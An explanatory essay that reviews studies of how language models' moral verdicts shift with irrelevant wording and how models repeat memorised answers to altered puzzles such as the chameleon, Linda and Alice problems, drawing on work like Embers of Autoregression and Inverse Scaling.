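A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested for this using 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault in the original posts and then in edited copies.

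Small edits made no measurable difference. Removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the 8.3% that flipped on average when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's usual language, flipped 24.3%. Third-person retellings flipped the most, at 27.3%.

The retelling may not account for all of that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted the instructions to suit each kind of text, and changes to the instructions alone could flip many verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer writes standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Such changes also flipped verdicts from models with thinking mode on.

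In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to give her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him, with Claude 3.7 calling him "paternalistic". He wrote that sentence after the conversation about the tea, so it can't have changed how he behaved during it, though his lack of self-doubt may reflect on his character.

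This was a borderline case, and verdicts flipped most often in borderline cases. Edits changed 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9% of verdicts that the other person was at fault. When the arguments are nearly balanced, either verdict may be defensible, so it is less alarming that a small edit can change it. The flips are still bad for the person asking, because 58% of them changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. Two people who had done the same thing could get opposite advice because they told the story differently.

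In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant before a moral question. The idea comes from experiments suggesting that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes shoppers more helpful. A prompt might begin with a short story about a foul smell, then continue with the word "Later" and a choice between helping a hit-and-run victim and ignoring them.

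In cases with an obviously right option, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by an average of 30 percentage points compared with no story. Most of that drop can't be due to the unpleasantness, because compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by no more than about 9 points in any model. The main cause seems to have been having any story before the question. By contrast, when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday conduct, unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by even more compared with a neutral one.

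All the models in the study are very small except GPT-4.1, which consistently showed smaller effects, and Shaw and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to stronger systems. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and it made some of them worse. The researchers also concede that whether a detail is irrelevant is partly a matter of opinion. In one reply, Qwen3 4B wrote that a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could make a bad choice more likely but would not make it right.

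### Evidence that models do respond to relevant facts

The meaning of a case also affects models' moral judgements. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or the press. People rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher on a six-point scale when the physician reported the fraud. All five models also gave higher ratings, by between 0.62 and 2.61 points. GPT-4o's rating rose by 2.27 points, almost twice as much as people's.

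That result is very different from GPT-4o-mini's judgements, which did not depend on whether the prisoners were guilty. But the two results come from different models and different kinds of edits. Reporting a fraud changes the main event of a story, whereas "rightfully" changes one word in a sentence that otherwise describes a good deed. A model could easily detect the first kind of change and miss the second.

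The models' ratings moved in the right direction, but their judgements of the case still differed from people's. People rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, but every model rated the one who reported it as more helpful. Llama 3.1 8B missed a major contrast, giving the physician 4.09 for silence and 4.08 for going to the press. Its averages for the four situations still correlated with people's at .92, so a high correlation does not rule out errors like this.

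*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tests whether models take account of more than one fact at a time. Ten frontier models judged individual acts, and then people described by two acts each. The researchers turned the judgements into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The sum of the two acts' scores accounted for 73% of the variation in the people's scores. In all ten models, the more extreme act counted for somewhat more than its share. Both results would be unlikely if the models had fixed on one familiar phrase and ignored the rest of the description.

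*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), the broadest study of relevant context, tested 22 models on cases where someone must choose whether to break a moral rule. In one case, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

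A survey of 132 people on 20 of the cases found shifts of a similar size. People's judgements shifted most when the victims were family, by about 12 points, and least when the text spelled out the benefits, by about 8. For most models, though, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. A model that agreed with people about the basic cases did not necessarily react to the added context as they did.

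Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they included no irrelevant changes for comparison. This is a serious gap because unpleasant but irrelevant stories had also made some models more willing to break a rule. A shift in that direction therefore doesn't prove that a model has understood why the new detail matters. Some of the additions are also closer to emphasis than to new facts. The hostages' screams, for example, stress a danger that was already part of the case.

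### Why a sound judge needs both

Sound moral judgement means changing the verdict when a relevant fact changes and keeping it otherwise, so a test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes. A model that recommended pulling the lever in every trolley case would pass any test of consistency, but it would recommend killing one person even when the five on the track were already dead. A model that answered at random would often change its verdict after a relevant change, so it would look responsive if the test included no other kind.

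How often a model changes its verdicts therefore means little without a comparison. Suppose a model changes 20% of its verdicts when researchers alter a decisive fact. If it changes only 2% when they alter the weather, it is responding to something important in the case, even if it often misses the change. But the 20% is no evidence of moral judgement if altering the weather changes just as many verdicts.

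GPT-4o-mini seems to have been too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to meaning. It approved equally of freeing the innocent and the guilty, yet in the footbridge case its share of yes answers rose from 7% to 92% when the question changed from whether the user should push to whether pushing is permissible. Those questions differ, since one can think an act permissible without advising it, but GPT-4o answered no to both.

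Whether a detail is relevant can itself be a moral question. Many people think a parent may break a law to help their own sick child but not to help a stranger, while others think morality requires impartiality. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could raise or lower Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity to such details by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A developer using this method would still have to decide how sensitive the model should be.

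Researchers can avoid most of that dispute by starting with cases where it is obvious which details matter, and editing each one in two ways. In the transfusion case, one version would have the parents consent, and the model should no longer advise overriding them. The other would keep their refusal and change only the hospital's name, and the model's advice should stay the same.

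## How do we know that memory of the original causes the error?

When a model advises doctors to override parents who have already consented, the wrong answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model remembered the usual case and answered that one. The model may instead be unable to reach the right answer however the question is worded, or the question may be so unclear that a careful person could get it wrong too.

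Researchers can test whether an error comes from memory or from an inability to reason by rewording the question. A model that can't do the reasoning should fail in any wording, whereas a model misled by a famous text should do better once the question stops resembling that text. A context-shifted version retells the altered puzzle in a new setting and vocabulary but keeps its logic and answer. If a model solves the original and the context-shifted version but fails the altered one, it evidently can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording probably caused the error.

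Unclear questions are harder to rule out this way, because a retelling can keep an ambiguity or accidentally remove it. Someone has to read each question and check that it has only one reasonable answer.

The evidence from this comparison is all from logic puzzles. Nobody seems to have published a test that uses all three versions of a moral dilemma, so for ethics cases we have to argue partly by analogy.

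### Chameleons and football fans

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles from Wikipedia and puzzle websites. They edited each one as lightly as they could to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers in turn. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. The altered version stops after two people, which leaves 50 lockers open, but Gemini still answered 10.

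Another puzzle, about chameleons, illustrates all three versions. In the original, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't. Dividing the three counts by 3 leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting takes one chameleon away from two of the colours and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a remainder in the same way as taking away one, so every meeting lowers all three remainders by one (with 0 going round to 2). The remainders therefore always stay different from each other. If all 45 chameleons were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder, which is impossible.

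The altered version changes 13 to 15, so there are now as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. This version can be solved without remainders, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

In the context-shifted version, there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both decide they are wrong and switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, so everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

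Four people marked the answers to the 97 original puzzles and their altered versions by hand, because some puzzles ask for a strategy rather than a number. All ten models did worse on the altered versions than on the originals, even though the altered versions are easier. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6% on the altered versions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4% to 17.5%. OpenAI's o3 fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

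A model that had worked out the remainder proof for itself would probably be able to pair off two equal groups. But a model might have memorised the proof and be poor at this sort of puzzle in general, in which case it would fail the altered version for lack of ability. The context-shifted versions test whether the model lacks that ability.

### The same puzzle in new words

Malek and colleagues wrote context-shifted versions for 64 of the altered puzzles, those whose answer is a number or a simple category such as yes or no. Nine models answered all three versions, with these results:

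| Model | Original | Altered | Context-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |

All nine models did better on the context-shifted versions than on the altered ones. Their average score was 68% on the originals, 52% on the altered versions and 62% on the context-shifted ones. The new wording recovered about two thirds of the points lost to the edits, although the logic was the same as in the altered versions and the answer was no more obvious.

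The gain for a single model can be small. o3 gained 5 points, or about three puzzles, and the original edits had not lowered its score on this subset. The fact that all nine models improved is stronger evidence, but they answered the same puzzles, so a few lucky rewrites could have raised all their scores.

Memory also can't explain all the errors, because the context-shifted versions were supposed to be trivial and o1 still got 41% of them wrong. Some of those failures must come from carelessness, weak reasoning or unclear questions. The hand-marked scores can't be used to estimate how many, since they don't fit the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only six of the 97 originals wrong when people marked them, but in the table it got about 18 of these 64 wrong. Malek and colleagues must have used different runs or a different way of marking, so the table's columns can be compared with one another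 but not with the earlier figures.

A more serious worry is that the team's way of choosing puzzles favoured the result. The team instructed the people editing the puzzles to check that large models still gave the original's solution or answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't. For the context-shifted versions, the team had o1 or a Gemini Flash model rewrite the puzzles, and kept a rewrite only if the same model could solve it. This selection would probably have produced some of the 10-point recovery even if memory had played no part, just as students picked for one bad exam tend to do better on the next.

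In a better experiment, researchers would write both versions of every puzzle before showing any of them to a model, and keep every puzzle in the results. Until someone does that, we can trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

### What the wrong answers contain

The replies themselves provide evidence that doesn't depend on comparing scores. Malek and colleagues checked each reply for assumptions or steps that belong to the original puzzle or its solution but not to the altered one. They call this context corruption (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call much the same thing phantom recall). Malek's team found it in 80 of the 97 answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 76 from GPT-4o, 38 from o1 and 34 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the fewest.

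Most of the wrong answers contained these traces. o1 got 39 of the altered puzzles wrong, and 32 of those answers contained material from the original. In 22 of them, o1 gave almost exactly the original solution, an error the team calls delirium. Of GPT-4o's 78 wrong answers, 63 contained traces of the original. The team left o3 and DeepSeek-R1 out of this count because they often gave only a final answer, but their wrong answers also usually matched the original's.

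A puzzle about a woman named Linda provides an example of a delirious reply. The original describes her as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then asks which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option because it suits her, but two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is active in the feminist movement. o1 explained the classic fallacy at length and chose the bank teller. The rule it cited is true but doesn't apply to the altered version, because neither option combines two claims.

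Sometimes a reply includes the fact that should have changed the answer. In one altered river crossing, the boat can carry 300 kg instead of the original 100 kg. The four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg in all, so a single trip is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and wrote that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and recommended five crossings.

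Inability alone seems unlikely to produce such replies. A model that couldn't do the arithmetic might give any wrong number, but that wouldn't explain why it gives the number that is right for another puzzle, or invents an obstacle that exists only in that puzzle. The selection problem also matters less here, because choosing puzzles on which models repeat the old solution makes the error look more common than it is but doesn't cause the models to repeat that solution.

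The model may recall a different puzzle from the one the team altered. In one altered version, the task is to work out how many socks a man must take from a drawer in the dark to have one for each foot, when colour no longer matters. The answer is two. In the original, he needs to be certain of a black pair, and the answer is 38. o1 answered four, which is the solution to another well-known puzzle, about getting a matching pair from three colours. The term "remembered answer" therefore has to include standard solutions to similar puzzles, as well as the solution to the original.

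### Right answers from the wrong proof

Context corruption also appeared in correct answers. GPT-4o got 19 of the altered puzzles right, and 13 of those answers contained leftovers from the original. For o1, 6 of 58 correct answers did.

o1's answer to the altered chameleon puzzle is one of them. It defined a quantity, S, as the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones, and looked only at the remainder when S is divided by 3. No meeting changes that remainder. At the start, S is 15 + 30 = 45, which leaves 0. If all 47 chameleons were purple, S would be 47, which leaves 2. If all were yellow, it would be 94, which leaves 1. If all were maroon, it would be 0, which leaves 0. Only maroon matches the start, so o1 concluded that the chameleons can all turn maroon.

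o1's conclusion is correct but doesn't follow from its argument. The remainder shows that the chameleons can't all become purple or all become yellow, but not that they can all become maroon. Three yellow chameleons alone on an island pass the same test for maroon (S is 6, which leaves 0), yet they will stay yellow forever because there are no chameleons of another colour to meet. In the altered version, they can all become maroon because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off, which o1 never mentioned. It ran the original puzzle's proof, found that the contradiction had gone, and concluded that the answer was yes.

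Gemini 1.5 Pro tried the remainder proof on the same puzzle, treated 47 as if it left a remainder of 1, and answered no. Both models started with the original puzzle's proof, but only Gemini made an arithmetic error.

One can partly defend o1. A good mathematics student also recognises a type of problem and tries the usual method, and remainders are sensible to try on the chameleon problem, though a good student would notice at some point that two of the groups were the same size. Deciding that a step is left over from the original problem also takes judgement, and a single marker, who knew the original, judged most of the answers.

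### When new words make a puzzle harder

If models do rely on memory of the wording, rewording an original puzzle should have the opposite effect and make them less accurate, because the answer they remember is correct for that puzzle.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, tested this on two famous grid puzzles, the Zebra puzzle and the Einstein puzzle. Each gives clues about a row of five houses, linking details such as colours, pets and drinks, and the solver works out what belongs where. Beyer and Reed translated every clue into symbols and then replaced the original words with new ones, such as hobbies instead of drinks, while keeping the logic the same. They scored each answer by the share of the 25 cells that the model filled in correctly. Random guessing averages 20%.

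GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories, both models dropped to about the level of guessing. They dropped just as far when the categories stayed the same and only the items changed, such as yellow to azure. DeepSeek-R1 kept a high score with one or two categories replaced, but declined when more were replaced.

When Beyer and Reed replaced only some of the categories, R1 made errors only in the replaced rows. The clues tie the rows together, so a solver working from them who made a mistake about hobbies should also make mistakes about pets. R1 seems to have already memorized the answers for the familiar rows.

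These models were also bad at grid puzzles in general. Beyer and Reed generated 4,250 new grid puzzles, and the models with downloadable weights did about as well on the reworded famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, filled in only 34% of the cells correctly on new five-by-five grids. The models had relied on memory for the original famous puzzles and largely lacked the ability to solve them by reasoning. In the chameleon puzzle, by contrast, models often had the ability they needed, but memory seems to have kept them from using it.

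The Zebra test therefore isolates memory fairly well, but only as a cause of right answers. The solution stayed the same, so the test can't show a model giving an old answer where a new one is needed. It does indirectly support Malek and colleagues' result. Rewording lowered scores when the remembered answer was correct and raised them when it was wrong. A general effect of rewording, such as simpler sentences or rarer vocabulary, could explain one of these changes but probably not both.

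However, most models did better on the Zebra puzzle when Beyer and Reed put the clues into plain, uniform sentences than when they used the text found on the web. If memory depended on the exact text, the web version should have been the easiest. Beyer and Reed suggest that the passive sentences of the original made it harder to follow. Recall may also depend more on the nouns than on the sentences around them, which would explain why the word "azure" hurt performance so much. The samples are small, with only three attempts for each model and kind of rewording.

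### Did the models take the edit for a typing error?

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, put the typing-error objection to a direct test.

RoR-Bench is a collection of 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly brain-teasers and school exercises. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. They close the gap at 130 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Seventeen people wrote the edits under instructions to avoid ambiguity, and moderators checked each pair, so unclear questions are less of a concern than in most tests.

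o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 86% to 23%. Across all the models, the average drop was 52 percentage points. The size of the drop owes something to the design, since the team had picked originals that leading models could already solve.

Yan and colleagues then put a statement before every problem, guaranteeing that the problem contained no mistakes and telling the model to follow its literal meaning. If the models had been correcting what looked like typing errors, this should have stopped them. o1's score on the altered versions rose from 30% to 41% and R1's from 23% to 26%, but the average gap between originals and altered versions narrowed only from 52 points to 47. Correcting apparent typos may therefore explain some of the errors, apparently more of o1's than of R1's, but not most of them. Showing a model the original problem and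 its solution as an example should have made the difference easy to spot, but it raised o1's score to only 38%.

RoR-Bench has no context-shifted versions, so it can't show how many of the altered problems a model could have solved in unfamiliar words. This matters most for 32 text problems that have no solution, of which o1 answered 14% correctly and GPT-4.5 answered 13%. When Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 both the guarantee and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, its score rose to 58%. GPT-4.5 could apparently recognise many of these problems as unsolvable, but it seems to have assumed that a question in this form must have an answer. A model could learn that assumption from exam questions in general without having memorised any of these problems.

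The benchmark's 57 pairs of pictures offer a better clue about memory. Many pair a famous optical illusion, such as two patches that look different but are the same shade, with an altered picture or question. GPT-4o scored 87% on the originals and 15% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 63% to 38%. Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 were much more likely than the Claude models to name the illusion a picture came from. The models that recognised the originals best scored highest on them and lowest on the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues found the same trade-off with riddles, where models did better on the riddles they could recite and worse on altered versions of them. Neither comparison is an experiment, since the models or riddles may differ in other ways, but weak reasoning wouldn't explain why models do worse on altered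 versions of the puzzles they know better.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Small edits to a question can also cause a model to make errors when there is no famous original to remember. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, built a test from one simple question: if Alice has some number of brothers and some number of sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister.

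The team changed only the two numbers, which affects neither the logic nor the difficulty, and asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. The accuracy of other models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, also varied widely between pairs.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models lacked some basic skill by keeping the description of the family and changing the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original one about Alice's brother. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three, so they could read the numbers, add them up and count Alice as a girl. They couldn't reliably combine these steps from the brother's point of view.

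This is good evidence of fragility but not of memory. The team wrote the question themselves, so there was no well-known answer for the model to recall, and there is no reason to think one pair of numbers is much more common on the web than the other. In tests that compare only originals with altered versions, a drop in performance after a small edit may reflect this same instability. It could also have affected the results for the football fans, since that retelling changed the numbers as well as the setting. The effects of the numbers should roughly cancel out over 64 puzzles, but they might not for any single puzzle.

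Reasoning before answering reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. On a version about male and female friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, although it scores 97% on a standard set of much harder mathematics problems. o1-preview and o3-mini were more consistent, but the team couldn't rule out that their training data included similar questions.

To examine that possibility, Nezhurina and colleagues controlled a model's exposure to the Alice question, which none of the other tests did. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never answered the question correctly, on further examples of it. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on most pairs of numbers, but it did poorly on a closely related question with both Alice and Bob in the family. The apparent skill was tied to the form of the question used in training.

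Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern without any intervention by the team. It did very well on the Alice question, which had been public since May 2024, and badly on the unpublished version with Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the published question had entered the model's training data. But the model came out in June 2024, which left very little time for that to happen, and the longer question might simply have been harder for it.

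The Llama experiment shows that seeing a question in training can raise a model's score without giving it a general ability. But even this experiment doesn't show that seeing a question makes a model fail when someone changes it. To test that, researchers would train a model on a puzzle invented for the experiment, change one fact, and compare its answers to the changed puzzle with those of an otherwise identical model that had never seen the original.

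### Can the same be shown for moral dilemmas?

Studies of moral judgement mostly try to avoid the effects of memory instead of measuring them. Sauter and Schirmer chose newly written dilemmas partly because the trolley problem is probably in models' training data. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares models with people on established moral cases and on new ones, but the new cases were also designed to be harder, requiring the reader to notice which facts matter morally. If a model did worse on them, the cause could be either the unfamiliar text or the added difficulty. Schröder and colleagues changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in the item about convicted prisoners, but they didn't test a third version in different words, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini could make the distinction elsewhere.

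*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) has the closest thing to a context-shifted dilemma, a retelling of the trolley problem as an aeroplane crash called the "trolley in the skies". GPT-4o chose to divert the trolley every time but took the matching action in the air only 75% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 100% to 46%, while Aya-23 35B rose from 30% to 100%. Llama 3.1 70B acted every time in both versions. The familiar wording evidently affected some models' answers, but the study had no altered version with an agreed answer, so we can't tell which of the two replies was the mistake. The change in answers might also reflect a moral distinction between a plane and a trolley.

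A proper test wouldn't be hard to write. It could pose the same choice as the trolley case with five dead people on the track, but in a different story. Floodwater is pouring towards a cellar that holds five corpses, and turning a valve would send it into a cellar where someone is asleep. If a model would pull the lever but leave the valve alone, it can recognise a pointless killing, and the trolley must be what misleads it. If it would also turn the valve, the error has a more general cause than memory of one famous story.

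Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence for the ethics puzzles is the content of the replies. Models added a refusal to the transfusion case and a mother to the surgeon riddle, just as Claude added an overloaded boat. Memory is therefore the most likely explanation for those errors. The replies don't show how often a model would have judged the case correctly if it had been worded differently. The evidence for memory is also weaker for drug warnings and unfamiliar acts, where there may be no single original.

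Moral cases are harder than logic puzzles to retell without changing the problem. A puzzle about chameleons can be retold with football fans because nothing depends on what they are, but moving the transfusion case from a hospital to a ship would change who has authority over the child, which might matter. It is also hard to disguise a case so that a model won't recognise it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to retell posts from the forum Am I the Asshole? without the forum's language or structure, then asked the same model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum. It answered no all three times for only 7.2% of them. The model may have been too ready to say yes to any story about a personal quarrel, but a researcher who retold the trolley problem with valves and cellars would still need to check whether models recognised it.

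## Why does the remembered version outweigh the words in the question?

Memory of the original puzzle explains where the wrong answer comes from, but not why a model favors it over the words in the prompt. When someone asks about a trolley heading for five dead people, the word "dead" is in the prompt and the original story isn't. A model that weighs five lives against one is still following the story it remembers instead of the one it was given.

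The likely process has four steps:

1. The model recognises the text. A runaway trolley, a lever and five people on a track match a story that appeared many times in its training data.
2. The usual continuation becomes probable. In the training data, that opening leads to a discussion of whether to sacrifice one life for five.
3. The edited word pulls the other way. "Dead" makes the usual discussion less probable, but it is one word in a paragraph that otherwise fits the original.
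4. The reply builds on itself. A model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the text it continues. Once it has written that this is the classic trolley problem, the classic arguments become more probable still.

Researchers have observed that models recognise familiar problems, and that old solutions can take over as a model's reasoning continues. They have also measured how much models favour probable text on simple tasks such as decoding ciphers, and how stored facts compete with facts stated in the prompt on questions about capital cities. We are inferring that these last two effects also decide the answer to an altered dilemma, because nobody seems to have examined a model's internal workings while it answered one.

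Recognising the original problem doesn't by itself produce the error. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025), which presents classic computing problems in different guises, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote out. R1 named the underlying problem about 70% of the time. It named the problem almost as often when the textbook version had been inverted, but in those cases it often wrote that this was not the textbook problem. A model can evidently recognise the original and notice the change, so something else must determine which one shapes the answer.

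### The pull of probable text

The best-known account of this pull is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024). Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues argue that a system developed for one job keeps traces of it when people use it for another. A model trained to predict web text should therefore do better when the right answer is the kind of text the web contains, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

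"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that a model's accuracy would depend on how probable the task, the correct answer and the question were in its training data. Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, show all three effects. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no harder to decode but about 60 times rarer, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much worse at it.

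To test the effect of the output, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher's shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentence. They made improbable sentences by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order. The decoding procedure is the same for both kinds, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and only 13% of the improbable ones. The input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, so that the ordinary or improbable sentence was the input, it got 21% of the ordinary ones right and 11% of the improbable ones.

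GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. For one message encoded with a shift of 12, the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the output with Bayes' rule, which for this purpose says:

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer)

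The first factor on the right measures how well the question fits a given answer. The second is the prior, meaning how probable the answer is before the details of this particular question are taken into account. When only one answer fits, the prior shouldn't matter, because every other answer has a fit of zero. But a neural network rarely estimates anything as exactly zero. Several wrong answers keep a little probability, and a strong prior can then lift one of them above the right answer. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model actually calculates these two factors, only that it should behave somewhat as if it did.)

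The surgeon riddle fits this account well. "The surgeon is the boy's mother" is a very common ending for this kind of text. The statement that the surgeon is the boy's father ought to rule that ending out, but if the model treats the statement only as strong evidence, the prior can still outweigh it.

In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It failed when the formula was changed slightly, to multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. But its wrong answer, 457.6, was not the Fahrenheit answer, 622.4. An unfamiliar task can make a model less accurate without making it repeat the familiar solution, so the rarity of altered puzzles can't by itself explain why models give remembered answers so often. The high prior probability of those particular answers has to explain it.

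Malek and colleagues extend this research by connecting it to their results on altered puzzles. McCoy and colleagues tested two models from 2023 on tasks such as ciphers and counting, not on famous problems with a decisive fact changed. They claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. They analysed only next-word prediction, not the later training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

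### When larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize contest produced simpler cases of models following memorised text instead of an instruction. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the organisers asked the public for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Four of the winners were what they called "strong prior" tasks, where the prompt conflicts with something models have learned very well.

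In one of these, Memo Trap, the model has to complete a quotation so that it ends in a given word. For example, it has to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and the test compares the probability of "heavy" with that of "fonder". In Redefine, the prompt sets π to 462 and the model has to give the first digit of π. In Resisting Correction, the model has to copy a sentence without fixing its spelling mistake. People find these tasks easy, and they agreed with the intended answer on every example the organisers checked.

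On Memo Trap, almost every family of models got worse as it got larger. GPT-4 scored below chance and lower than all the GPT-3 models. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. A model too small to have learned the proverb also can't be misled by it. The task's designers admit it is flawed, because a model that picks "fonder" might still add more words and end with "heavy".

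On some of the prize tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again in still larger models, but *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) cautions that this didn't mean the tasks were solved. The largest model often did no better than the smallest. On Memo Trap, Google's PaLM recovered slightly at its largest size but stayed below chance. Including worked examples in the prompt, or having the model write out its reasoning, could also change the trend.

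These models are now old, but *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) found a similar effect of size. It tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The larger models gave the stored answer more often. Part of the reason was again that small models had no stored answer to give. Some couldn't name the author of a single book in the test, even when the prompt didn't name a wrong one. But most of the models knew the capitals, and size still made a difference there.

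On average, though, the 31 models gave the stored capital only 30% of the time. The largest model had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), so the study can't show whether today's leading systems follow the same trend.

### One changed word in a familiar passage

In some conditions, leading models very readily accept statements that contradict what they have learned. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before a factual question, for example naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If one sentence can override a fact the model has learned, it seems odd that a plain statement of a surgeon's sex doesn't change its answer.

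The surrounding text may determine whether a model follows the changed words. Jeripity Venkata compares two seemingly contradictory earlier studies. In one, researchers changed only the correct name in a passage to a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers had fluent passages written to support the false claim, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. The studies used different models, so the passages may not explain the whole gap. An altered dilemma closely resembles the passage with one name replaced, because every other sentence in it still supports the original.

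Similarly, when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-sentence contradiction with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) elaborating the false claim, all 31 models became more likely to follow it. Nobody seems to have tested this on ethics cases, but if the same effect holds there, models should override the parents less often when the transfusion case mentions their consent several times and describes them signing the form.

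The way someone asks the question also affects whether a model follows the text. Jeripity Venkata found that when told to rely only on the document, models followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who poses a riddle gives neither instruction, but riddles usually call for knowledge that isn't in the text, so a model may respond as if it had been told to use its own knowledge.

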